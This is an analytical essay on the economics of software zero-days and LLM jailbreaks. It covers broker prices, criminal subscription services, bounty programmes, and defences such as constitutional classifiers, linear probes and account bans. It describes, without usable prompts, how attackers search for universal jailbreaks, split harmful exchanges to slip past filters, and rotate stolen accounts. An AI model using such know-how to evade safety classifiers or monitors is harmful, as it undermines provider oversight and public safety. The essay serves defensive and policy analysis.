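Exploit brokers buy zero-days from the people who find them and resell them, often to governments or spyware companies. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, budgeted $30 million for its 2024 buying programme, according to TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Crowdfense offered $5–7 million for iPhone exploits, up to $5 million for Android exploits and up to $3 million for Chrome exploits.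 Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has offered up to $20 million, according to Red Hot Cyber.

The highest offers are for a complete set of exploits that takes over a device remotely without the owner clicking on anything. Actual payments may differ from these offers. Operation Zero's head, Sergey Zelenyuk, suggested that his competitors probably paid more than their public lists showed, according to SecurityWeek. Records of actual payments are rare. Rescana, a security vendor, reports that investigators traced $1.3 million in cryptocurrency between Operation Zero and Peter Williams, an insider now in custody over a theft of exploits. That total covers several transactions, so it doesn't give the price of any one exploit.

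Brokers can pay so much because they don't tell the software's maker about the flaw, which keeps the exploit useful to the customer. ForkLog compares their offers with bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws in their own products. Google's record bounty was $605,000, for an Android exploit that combined five flaws. Crowdfense's top offer for Android is about eight times as much.

A secret flaw can also stay useful for years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's 2017 study for RAND, found that zero-days lasted 6.9 years on average. The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or longer, with no pattern that would let a buyer predict which. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, puts the chance that someone else finds and discloses the same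 flaw at 5.7% a year. At that rate, a flaw has about an 84% chance of getting through three years without anyone else disclosing it.

Labour explains little of an exploit's price. RAND found that developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days once someone had found a suitable flaw, and that scarcity and usefulness affected the price more. Buyers who need constant access also have to keep replacing exploits that stop working. Another RAND study estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost $125–375 million over five years, or $5–15 million per weapon per year. The range is wide because nobody knows how long the flaws will last or how complex the weapons will be.

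### How LLMs change the price of software flaws

LLMs can now search for these flaws, which affects the software market directly. Pesoli and colleagues use the word "bugonomics" for the study of how the value of a flaw changes when it becomes cheaper to find, prove or fix. They distinguish the cost of producing something from its price, which also depends on its usefulness to the buyer, its scarcity, the legal risk and the available substitutes. They calculate the cost of a confirmed flaw as:

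*Cost per confirmed flaw* = (*cost of generating reports* + *cost of checking them*) / (*number of reports* × *share that are real*)

LLMs mostly reduce the cost of generating vulnerability reports. In one campaign, Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs of its Mythos Preview model and found several dozen flaws. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each flaw cost less than $417–833 to find. But someone still has to check the reports. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports on the Firefox browser, and Mozilla accepted 22 of them as real. If an expert costing $100–250 an hour needs between half an hour and two hours per report, as Pesoli and colleagues assume, checking would add $255–2,545 to the cost of each accepted flaw. Under these assumptions, checking can cost more than searching.

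Turning a confirmed flaw into an exploit that a broker would buy is also difficult. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox flaws and got two crude exploits, which worked only because the test environment lacked some of the browser's security features. Pesoli and colleagues therefore expect unchecked reports to become cheap while reliable exploits remain expensive.

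Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports a steeper drop in costs, but for a flaw that Xint already knew was there. Xint, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, says that public models could not find this serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in May, but could find it for $43 in July and about $4 in September. Pesoli and colleagues warn against using such tests to estimate the cost of finding unknown flaws, because much of that cost comes from searching in the wrong places.

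So far, black-market prices seem to support Pesoli and colleagues. Oleg Skulkin of BI.ZONE told CNews in August 2026 that exploits for known flaws in web applications cost $500 to $10,000, while zero-days for corporate equipment started at $50,000 and could exceed $100,000. BI.ZONE saw no sharp changes in price. It says demand is steady because well-known AI tools fail to write complete, working exploits, so attackers still have to buy them from specialists.

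LLMs may also reduce the value of a zero-day by making it more likely that someone else will find it. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) uses the term "half-day" for a flaw that is still secret but lies in software that AI models are searching intensively, so a buyer has to assume that it won't last. Anthropic apparently expects more rediscovery too, and in 2027 it will shorten its deadline for disclosing serious flaws for this reason, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026). RAND's average lifespan of 6.9 years is therefore probably too long for zero-days in popular software in 2026.

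### What carries over to LLM exploits

Secrecy matters for LLM exploits too. When Timm and colleagues collected building blocks for their jailbreak tests, they mostly rewrote published prompts instead of copying them, because they expected providers to have patched the exact wording of popular ones. Buyers face the same uncertainty as buyers of software exploits. D'Antoine points out that customers for software exploits usually can't inspect an exploit before they pay, and a jailbreak is even easier to copy once someone has seen it.

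Exploits for hosted models don't have the same long life, because providers can block an exploit for every customer at once. In the RAND study of cyber weapons, by comparison, mobile phones got minor updates every 20 days on average, and industrial control systems every 178 days.

Substitutes affect the price even more. Someone who wants to read the messages on a specific person's iPhone needs an exploit that works on iPhones, but someone who wants malware doesn't care which model writes it. If Claude is hard to jailbreak, they can try Grok or run an uncensored model. Even the best jailbreak is therefore worth only as much as the jailbroken model's advantage over the best alternative.

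That advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports an estimate by Positive Technologies and ITMO University that open-weight models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months. Skilled criminals have taken an interest in open-weight models. Bitsight studied 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026), some forum members now rank models by how readily they comply.

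### A simple model of the price

The following model is an original simplification, not one taken from the studies cited here. A buyer will pay no more than it would cost him to find the exploit himself. He will also pay no more than he expects to gain from it. The highest price he will accept is therefore the lower of the two:

*P* = min(*S*, *q* × *G* × *T*)

*S* is the cost of searching for the exploit, *q* is the chance that it works, *G* is the weekly gain over the best unrestricted substitute, and *T* is the number of weeks the exploit lasts.

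Suppose a criminal could make an extra $300 a week with a jailbroken model. If a jailbreak for sale has a 50% chance of working and would last three weeks, the expected gain is 0.5 × $300 × 3 = $450.

If a buyer can find an exploit himself for $164, which is within FAR.AI's estimated range for Grok 4.5, he won't pay $450 for one. Even $164 is too much for an exploit that may be fake, because he would still have to search if it didn't work. If it has an even chance of failing, buying it saves him half the cost of a search on average, so he should pay at most $82. A beginner might pay more, since FAR.AI's figures leave out the work of building the toolkit.

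FAR.AI estimated that searching for a jailbreak costs more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. At that cost, this criminal won't search, but he still won't pay more than $450 for a jailbreak. A buyer would cover the cost of the search only if the jailbreak were worth at least about $9,500 a week to him, assuming it lasted as long and had the same chance of failure.

With a search too expensive to be an alternative, changing one assumption at a time gives:

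| Change to the example | Most the buyer will pay |
|---|---|
| None | $450 |
| The exploit lasts one week | $150 |
| A better open-weight model halves the weekly gain | $225 |
| The buyer can verify that the exploit works | $900 |
| The exploit is worth $10,000 a week to the buyer | $15,000 |

The model leaves out legal risk and assumes that buyers can estimate their gains, which many beginners can't. It is more useful for showing what raises or lowers prices than for predicting a particular price.

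### Why cheap subscriptions dominate

Few small-time criminals could justify paying thousands of dollars for a jailbreak, so a seller has to spread the cost of finding one over many customers. A subscription does this, and it also shifts to the seller the risk that a jailbreak will soon stop working. Customers pay monthly and can leave if the service stops working, so the seller has to keep finding new jailbreaks.

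Sellers can afford to keep finding new jailbreaks when the underlying model is easy to break. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for hacking on Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $581. If each jailbreak lasts three weeks, a $100-a-month subscription brings in about $69 per customer in that time, so nine customers would cover the search. At $14,200 per jailbreak, the seller would need more than 200 customers just to cover the search, about as many as the leaked WormGPT service had in total. This may be one reason why Kriminal relies mainly on Grok.

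Sellers' low running costs also help keep prices down. The reseller CloseRouter listed GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens, about 95% below the official API price of $1.12. Trim, the forum member who built a website scanner on jailbroken Claude, says he bought his key from a Telegram reseller for $4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*. Other sellers leave the cost of the model to the customer. The buyer of MONST3R-AI, an automated hacking tool, pastes in stolen API keys and sets a budget for the tool to spend.

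### How sales shorten an exploit's life

Each new customer increases the chance of losing the exploit. He may leak it, report it, or use it so carelessly that the provider notices. Suppose there is a weekly chance *b* that an exploit will fail even if nobody buys it, for example because the provider updates its filters. Each of the *n* buyers adds a further chance *d*. The expected life in weeks is then roughly:

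*T* = 1 / (*b* + *n* × *d*)

The table compares two exploits, using the same $300 a week and 50% chance that the exploit works. Without buyers, one would last three weeks and the other 6.9 years, RAND's average for a zero-day. Each buyer adds 2 percentage points to the weekly risk that an exploit stops working. This figure is invented.

| Buyers | Price each, short-lived exploit | Total sales | Price each, long-lived exploit | Total sales |
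|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $425 | $425 | $6,585 | $6,585 |
| 10 | $281 | $2,813 | $740 | $7,397 |
| 100 | $64 | $6,429 | $75 | $7,490 |

Selling the long-lived exploit to 100 people instead of one raises total sales by only 14%, because the extra buyers cut its life to a small fraction. The seller might as well find one customer who will pay for exclusive use, as zero-day brokers do. The short-lived exploit would soon fail anyway, so selling it to 100 people brings in about 15 times as much as selling it to one. This would explain why jailbreak sellers advertise to anyone on Telegram while brokers of iPhone exploits insist on secrecy.

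The calculation assumes that every buyer gains the same amount, so it understates the advantage of selling to one very rich customer. But the general pattern fits how software exploits are priced. Skulkin told CNews that sellers charge less when they are willing to supply more buyers.

### Why the market attracts fraud

In the example, the buyer has an even chance of getting goods that work. If he could be sure that they worked, he would pay up to $900 instead of $450, so honest sellers lose that difference because of the dishonest ones. George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer a price based on the average. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality and the price further.

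Suppose a working jailbreak is worth $900 to a buyer, and someone who has one can make $600 by using it himself. He would sell it to a buyer who was sure it worked. But if only half the jailbreaks for sale work and buyers can't tell which, a sensible buyer would offer at most $450, and he would not sell. If enough people like him leave the market, the share that work might fall to a fifth, and a sensible buyer would then offer at most $180.

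Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio applied this idea to online markets for stolen bank details in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009). Cheats who took the money and delivered nothing acted like a tax on every deal. Herley and Florêncio argued that the market had two tiers, in which organised groups traded with people they trusted, while newcomers dealt with the cheats on open channels. If the same is true of LLM exploits, public adverts mostly come from the worse tier.

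Lin and colleagues found that some sellers on the open market cheat their customers. Those customers have little recourse. Nikita Pryamukhin of Solar told Ведомости that someone who has bought a hacking tool is unlikely to ask the police for help getting a refund. Even an honest seller may be careless with customers' data. Help Net Security reports that a 2026 breach of a WormGPT service exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users.

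Akerlof's theory doesn't fully explain why people keep buying, because the buyers in it know that many of the goods are bad and offer less. Maksim Dolginin of the Russian company Cloud.ru says that sellers of criminal AI profit from hype and from customers who don't know enough to judge what they are buying. Such customers may keep overpaying, so bad products can survive without driving the price down.

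Sellers whose products work can prove it. A free trial like Trim's costs little, and a monthly subscription limits what the customer can lose. A seller's own figures are less convincing. MONST3R-AI's seller claims it found 1,072 flaws on 199 computers, but the number comes from his own dashboard and Bitsight could not verify it.

### Whether an expensive private market exists

If the model is right, stronger safeguards should gradually end the trade in cheap jailbreaks for the best-defended LLMs. Sellers would offer the few remaining jailbreaks privately, at high prices, to buyers with a lot to gain. Pesoli and colleagues report a similar change for phones and browsers, where brokers' prices rose as the products became harder to break.

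There are hints of such a market for LLM exploits. Discord users asked for secrecy in 2023, and ZeroFox found no Fable 5 jailbreaks for sale on Telegram, which would make sense if sellers kept them off public channels. Some criminal chatbots also cost up to $3,000 a year, according to Ведомости.

None of this shows that anyone has bought an expensive jailbreak for a well-defended model. The costly chatbots may run on ordinary open-weight models, and the silence on Telegram could equally mean that nobody had a working jailbreak to sell. Good evidence would include a payment record or leaked negotiation, and an independent test showing that the jailbreak worked on a current model. The vendor reports, forum studies and leaks described so far contain no such case. A private market would be hard to observe, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no such market exists.

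Such a market may also stay small. The buyers with the most to gain, such as intelligence agencies, can often afford to employ their own experts. The UK's AISI needed about seven hours of expert time to jailbreak one of the harder models it tested in 2025, which is a minor expense for a government. Other buyers can switch to a different model. A jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 isn't worth $14,200 to someone who can spend $206 on a search and do nearly the same work with Grok 4.5.

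Criminals may not need an LLM exploit at all. Pesoli and colleagues point out that attackers choose the cheapest reliable method, and stolen passwords or phishing often cost less than a new software flaw. Stronger safeguards could therefore push most buyers towards other tools instead of making them pay more. An expensive private market is most likely where one model is far ahead of every substitute, but such a lead probably won't last long, because open-weight models lag by only 5 to 13 months.

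### Bounties and competitions

The best-documented high prices for jailbreaks come from the companies that make the models. OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026. Anthropic's top reward was $25,000 in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offered up to $35,000 in March 2026, though the company has elsewhere given its maximum as $45,000.

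| Terms | OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty Program |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biology challenge | A new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Smaller rewards | Possible for partial success | Sliding scale, based on detail and accuracy |
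| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants |
| Confidentiality | Non-disclosure agreement | Non-disclosure agreement, which covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |

These are maximum rewards, and few people are likely to receive them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reserved the $25,000 for the first person to get answers to all five questions with one prompt, from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation. Someone with a 5% chance of being first would earn $1,250 on average, before counting the time spent. Neither company's programme page gives the number of rewards it has paid, so the advertised amounts are weak evidence of what finders earn.

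Anthropic makes the search cheaper by giving participants free access to a copy of its latest model with the same classifiers. Unlike criminals, participants don't have to pay for attempts or hide from the provider.

Most jailbreaks don't qualify for these rewards. OpenAI excludes ordinary jailbreaks from its wider Safety Bug Bounty. The Future of Life Institute found that Google's programme also excluded jailbreaks in July 2025, that Meta's covered only privacy and security problems, and that DeepSeek had no programme.

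Anthropic has since started paying for jailbreaks that help with hacking, which are closer to what criminals want. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) explains that the company grades these partly on how hard they are to discover, how easily they can be turned into a tool, and how many new capabilities they provide. A criminal buyer would pay for similar qualities, because a jailbreak that is hard to discover is expensive to search for, and one that provides more capabilities brings a larger gain.

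Mozilla's 0DIN also pays outside researchers for jailbreaks, and competition organisers buy attacks in bulk. The prizes offered in a contest run by Dziemian and colleagues worked out to $4.63 per successful prompt injection. Many participants probably entered for practice or reputation as well as money. The organisers also received many variations on the same attacks, so the cost per distinct idea was higher.

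No study cited here measures whether bounties draw sellers away from crime. Pesoli and colleagues argue that, for software, higher rewards mean sellers give up more money by refusing the legal option, but that private buyers will still pay for stealth and exclusive use. They expect legal programmes to receive more of the ordinary flaws while the best exploits go to brokers. Google paid more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, but brokers still advertise far higher prices for a single exploit.

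LLM exploits may divide the other way, with the companies offering their largest rewards for the rarest jailbreaks and the ordinary ones going to forums and Telegram. In the pricing example, 100 sales of a short-lived exploit brought in only about $6,400, so someone with a universal biology jailbreak would earn much more by claiming a $50,000 reward legally. He might still refuse if a private buyer offers more, or if he wants public credit, since the programmes restrict what he can publish.

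Even if a bounty doesn't attract the seller of a jailbreak, one of his customers might report the jailbreak to collect it. This is one reason Anthropic doubts that would-be weapon makers can buy strong universal jailbreaks. However, the customer would be paid only if the company accepted him into its programme and judged the jailbreak to be new.

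## Defences and how they change the attacker's costs

A provider learns about one jailbreak from a bounty, but it still has to fix that jailbreak and make the next one harder to find. In the cost formula, an attacker pays *c* for each attempt and tests an average of *N* candidates for each success. Better filters raise *N*, while account bans and identity checks raise *c*. A patch shortens *T*, the number of weeks a jailbreak works, without making the search more expensive. Lawsuits and better protection of keys affect the people who sell access.

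### More attempts per success

Anthropic describes its filters in detail in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers start from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not discuss. The one for chemical weapons, for example, allows the model to explain the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. An LLM without refusal training then writes both permitted and forbidden questions and answers. Software translates and rewords them and adds known jailbreak techniques, and the researchers train the classifiers on the results.

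One classifier checks the prompt, and another scores the answer while the model is still writing it. If the score passes a threshold, the software cuts the answer off. The output classifier therefore has to predict from the first *k* tokens whether the complete answer will be harmful. The researchers train it by minimising

*L* = *λ* × *L*(next token) + Σ *L*(*y*, *p*(harmful | *t*₁, …, *tₖ*))

where *y* is the correct label for the whole answer. The sum penalises wrong predictions at every point in the answer. The other term, with weight *λ*, makes the classifier keep predicting the next token as well, which helps prevent overfitting.

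To measure what each layer contributes, Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the prompts that people had used to attack a prototype:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the model without safeguards gave few harmful answers, probably because the attackers often changed the meaning of the question to get it past the filters. The classifiers still made far more difference than refusal training.

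Those prompts came from a bounty programme in which 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten questions about weapons of mass destruction, for rewards of up to $15,000. The researchers' best estimate is that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is conservative. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

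The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which no company could accept in a product. The researchers then built a practical version focused on chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated attacks that used techniques absent from its training from 86% to 4.4%. An attacker who picked from these attacks at random would need about 23 attempts per success instead of 1.2, though one who learned which attacks worked would need fewer.

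The practical version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. An increase that small could be due to chance, although it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

People attacked Anthropic's classifiers again in a public demonstration in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break them. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from a grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a weapon maker could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also did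 not update the classifiers during the demonstration.

### Cheaper filters and internal monitors

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix a weakness in this design. Some harmful exchanges look innocent to a classifier that sees only the prompt or only the answer. Attacks that exploit this already had a drawback for the attacker, because they made the model less capable. Two that the researchers tested lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. But the gap between the two suggests that an attacker could find others that reduce the model's performance less.

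The researchers' solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the old filters, so to avoid running it on everything, they first put a smaller classifier in front of it that passed on about 10% of the traffic. In the final version, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, a monitor inside the model.

A model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes each token. The probe multiplies these by a set of learned weights *W* and adds a constant *b*:

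*p*(harmful) = *σ*(*W* · *activations* + *b*)

The function *σ* turns the total into a probability. During training, the researchers average the totals over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't make an exchange look harmful. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. On one open-weight model, for example, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

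The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The two tend to make different mistakes, so an attack that gets past one may still fail.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

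| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Added compute, relative to old filters | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

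The saving in compute is the most convincing result. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% of the compute needed to run the model, so a provider has little financial reason not to use such a filter.

The evidence for greater security is weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak. But at the old filters' rate, 198,000 queries would have produced only 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The combined results for the three newer systems, eight such vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, are better evidence of an improvement, though the researchers changed the questions and the rewards between tests.

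Anthropic's claim that refusals fell by 87% is based on comparing the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% increase that Sharma and colleagues measured on an earlier system. The old filters in the table refused 0.073%, so the final system's rate was only about a third lower. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* has since reported automated attacks that produce universal jailbreaks against such filters, including Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. Both companies confirmed the result and have developed mitigations. AISI notes that the work took months, and that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The tests against OpenAI also used accounts exempt from bans, and the repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned.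 Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system after the bounty participants had found none.

### A shorter life for each exploit

If some jailbreaks will always get through, the provider can try to limit how long they work. *Safeguards in 2025+*, a talk by a researcher at the UK's AISI, argued that preventing jailbreaks forever is probably too hard, and that finding and fixing them quickly is more realistic.

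A provider can build a patch from very few examples. Sharma and colleagues use an LLM to write new attacks, including long and multi-message ones, from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. They then train classifiers on these attacks and on harmless text. A provider that receives a report of a new technique can do the same, training on many variants instead of blocking one wording. That should hold up better than OpenAI's apparent 2023 safeguard against known prompts, which rewording largely defeated.

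Speed matters a lot to someone who sells jailbreaks by subscription. For the seller in the earlier example, who spends $581 on a search and charges $100 a month, the number of customers needed depends on how long the jailbreak lasts:

| Life of the jailbreak | Income per customer | Customers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | $69 | 9 |
| One week | $23 | 26 |
| One day | $3.29 | 177 |

If each jailbreak worked for only one day, the seller would have to find a new one every day and would need nearly as many paying customers as the leaked WormGPT service had.

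A provider can patch only the exploits it knows about. Public prompts and bounty reports are easy to collect, but a careful group that keeps a jailbreak to itself may avoid notice for much longer. Anthropic plans to staff its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which will speed up its response only to jailbreaks that someone reports.

A provider can also find and fix an exploit before release, which leaves attackers no time to use it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers attacked its classifiers before and after it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them prototypes, copies of the model without safeguards, and live access to the classifiers' scores. An outside attacker usually sees only whether a request gets through, so the testers had a large advantage.

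The testers built software that repeatedly improved a weak jailbreak until it became universal, a loop that attackers can also run. In another case, they found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of patching that one exploit. A redesign is better for the defender because it can block a whole group of related attacks at once. According to Davies, AISI also found attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, reported them and helped to fix them.

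Providers can run the simpler tests without a government's help. FAR.AI's random search on Grok 4.5 cost only about $3,650, which Grok's developer could afford before every release. Timm and colleagues argue that weaknesses that are easy to find this way are also easy to patch, and that developers could scale the search up to millions of prompts to produce training data. Testing this way is a fair standard for known techniques but is less reassuring about new ones, since the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well against fixed collections of attacks.

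### Why the government shut off Claude Fable 5

The most drastic response to a jailbreak so far was the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

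Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter ordering the suspension gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic later explained that the government acted because Amazon researchers had reported a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. CAISI then reviewed the safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

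Anthropic's fix was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 18 days went to building the classifier and how much to review and negotiation.

The suspension probably did little to hinder attackers. According to Anthropic, which has given the only detailed account, weaker models that stayed available could do the same work. Honest customers lost the most, with no access to the model for more than two weeks. On the published evidence, the response was out of proportion to the jailbreak, though the government may have known more than it put in the letter.

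Part of the problem was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now developing its draft severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on how much it adds to existing tools. A widely available jailbreak scores higher for severity than a secret one but would sell for less, so a high severity score doesn't imply a high price.

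### A higher price per attempt

Filters also make account bans possible, since every blocked request is evidence against the account that sent it. Anthropic says that in a live system it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and investigate them, though it did not do this in its demonstration. AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, because an automated search may be obvious in bulk even when each request looks ambiguous.

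A single flag, however, is poor evidence of an attack. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks (both figures are invented). A filter that catches 95 of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.05% of the other requests will flag about 5,095 requests, fewer than 2% of which will be attacks. A provider that banned people at the first flag would mostly ban honest users. Repeated flags are much better evidence. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests would be flagged 0.5 times on average, while an attacker who makes 1,275 attempts would be flagged about 1,200 times.

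The table applies different kinds of enforcement to the earlier example, in which a search takes 1,275 attempts and costs $64 in total. The other numbers are invented.

| Enforcement | Accounts lost | Cost of accounts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $64 |
| Ban after 50 requests, $5 accounts | 26 | $130 | $194 |
| Ban after 10 requests, $5 accounts | 128 | $640 | $704 |
| Ban after 50 requests, plus nine linked accounts each time | 260 | $1,300 | $1,364 |
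| Ban after 50 requests, $100 verified accounts | 26 | $2,600 | $2,664 |
| Ban after 10 requests, $100 verified accounts | 128 | $12,800 | $12,864 |

A provider can link accounts that belong to the same person, perhaps because they share a payment card, a device or unusual prompts. When it bans one, it can ban the others before the attacker has used them. An identity check like OpenAI's, which allows one verification per person, raises the price of an account because the attacker needs another person's documents for each new account.

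Better filters also add far more to the attacker's costs when combined with enforcement. If a filter makes successes ten times rarer, the attacker in the last row loses 1,275 accounts instead of 128, and the total cost rises to about $128,000. Without enforcement, the same filter raises the cost from $64 to only $638.

Attackers can get accounts easily, which weakens account bans. Stolen accounts have already passed the provider's checks, and a relay can spread an attack over many of them. Written rules don't prevent this. Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could read, 57 restricted automated access and 50 restricted passing the service on to others. Only 35 restricted the practice that matters most for account rotation, which is using several accounts or repeatedly claiming free allowances.

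Linking accounts also punishes some innocent people. Colleagues may share a payment card, and students at one university may share an internet address. A toxicologist or a security tester may set off the filters every day with legitimate work, which can look like an attack.

Verified-access programmes are meant to solve this by varying the safeguards according to who the user is. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards and Mythos 5 to vetted organisations that use it for defensive security work. A security company can then look for flaws without the public model's filters blocking its work, and those filters can be stricter because the people who most need the blocked abilities can get them another way.

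This arrangement makes each vetted account a better target for thieves. An attacker who takes over one gets a model with fewer safeguards and doesn't need a jailbreak, so providers have to protect these few accounts much more carefully than ordinary ones. Vetting also takes time and favours large organisations over independent researchers. After the suspension, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of government-approved US organisations before other partners.

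### Fewer sellers

Providers can also sue the people who sell access. Microsoft has sued members of Storm-2139, a group it accuses of using stolen keys to sell access to its AI services. A lawsuit can reveal who runs a service and help the provider seize the service's websites, but it is slow, and many sellers live in countries where a judgment would have little effect.

Closing one service may not affect the trade much either. The shutdown of the original WormGPT may have ended its developer's business, but customers who wanted an unrestricted chatbot could soon choose from several others with the same name.

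Cutting off supplies may work better against wrappers. A service like Kriminal stops working when its suppliers close its accounts. The operators can open new accounts or switch to an open-weight model, but they lose time and possibly customers. Suppliers can also close accounts without knowing who the operators are or where they live, while a court usually needs that information.

Relays are similarly vulnerable to losing their stolen keys, as Jet Night's outages show. The companies that own the keys can do most of the work of cutting off relays' access by keeping keys out of public code and revoking stolen ones quickly. Removing the relay software is harder because anyone who has downloaded a project can upload it again under another name after GitHub deletes it.

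Providers could do more damage to sellers by sharing what they learn. Some jailbreaks work on more than one company's models, so a seller can keep customers after a patch by moving them to a different model. If the company that patches first warns the others, the jailbreak may stop working on all of their models at about the same time. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for testing, and the draft severity scale would give companies a common way to describe what they find. Neither is evidence that sharing is already happening at scale, and the confidentiality agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain about could hinder it.

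None of the sources cited here measures whether takedowns or shared warnings have reduced sales. The effects of filters on attack success are much better documented.

### Weaker providers and open-weight models

All of these defences raise the cost of attacking one provider, but Timm and colleagues warn that someone blocked by one model's safeguards could look for another model that will help. If a weaker model is good enough for the job, better filters on the stronger one add almost nothing to the attacker's costs.

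Timm and colleagues propose raising the weakest providers to a minimum standard, under which known or easily discovered jailbreaks should not work reliably for requests about hacking or weapons of mass destruction. They recommend independent filters on prompts and answers, and monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals. Other companies already use such methods and have described them publicly, and Anthropic's probe costs so little that expense no longer seems a good excuse for going without them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 withstood the full set of attacks, and so did their successors, so these two companies' results weren't limited to a single model.

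Voluntary standards may not be enough to restrain a company that gains customers by refusing fewer requests. Without common rules, the public's safety depends on the least careful company with a capable model. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models. It would benefit from such rules, since it already pays for safeguards that some competitors would have to add, but that doesn't make the argument for them wrong.

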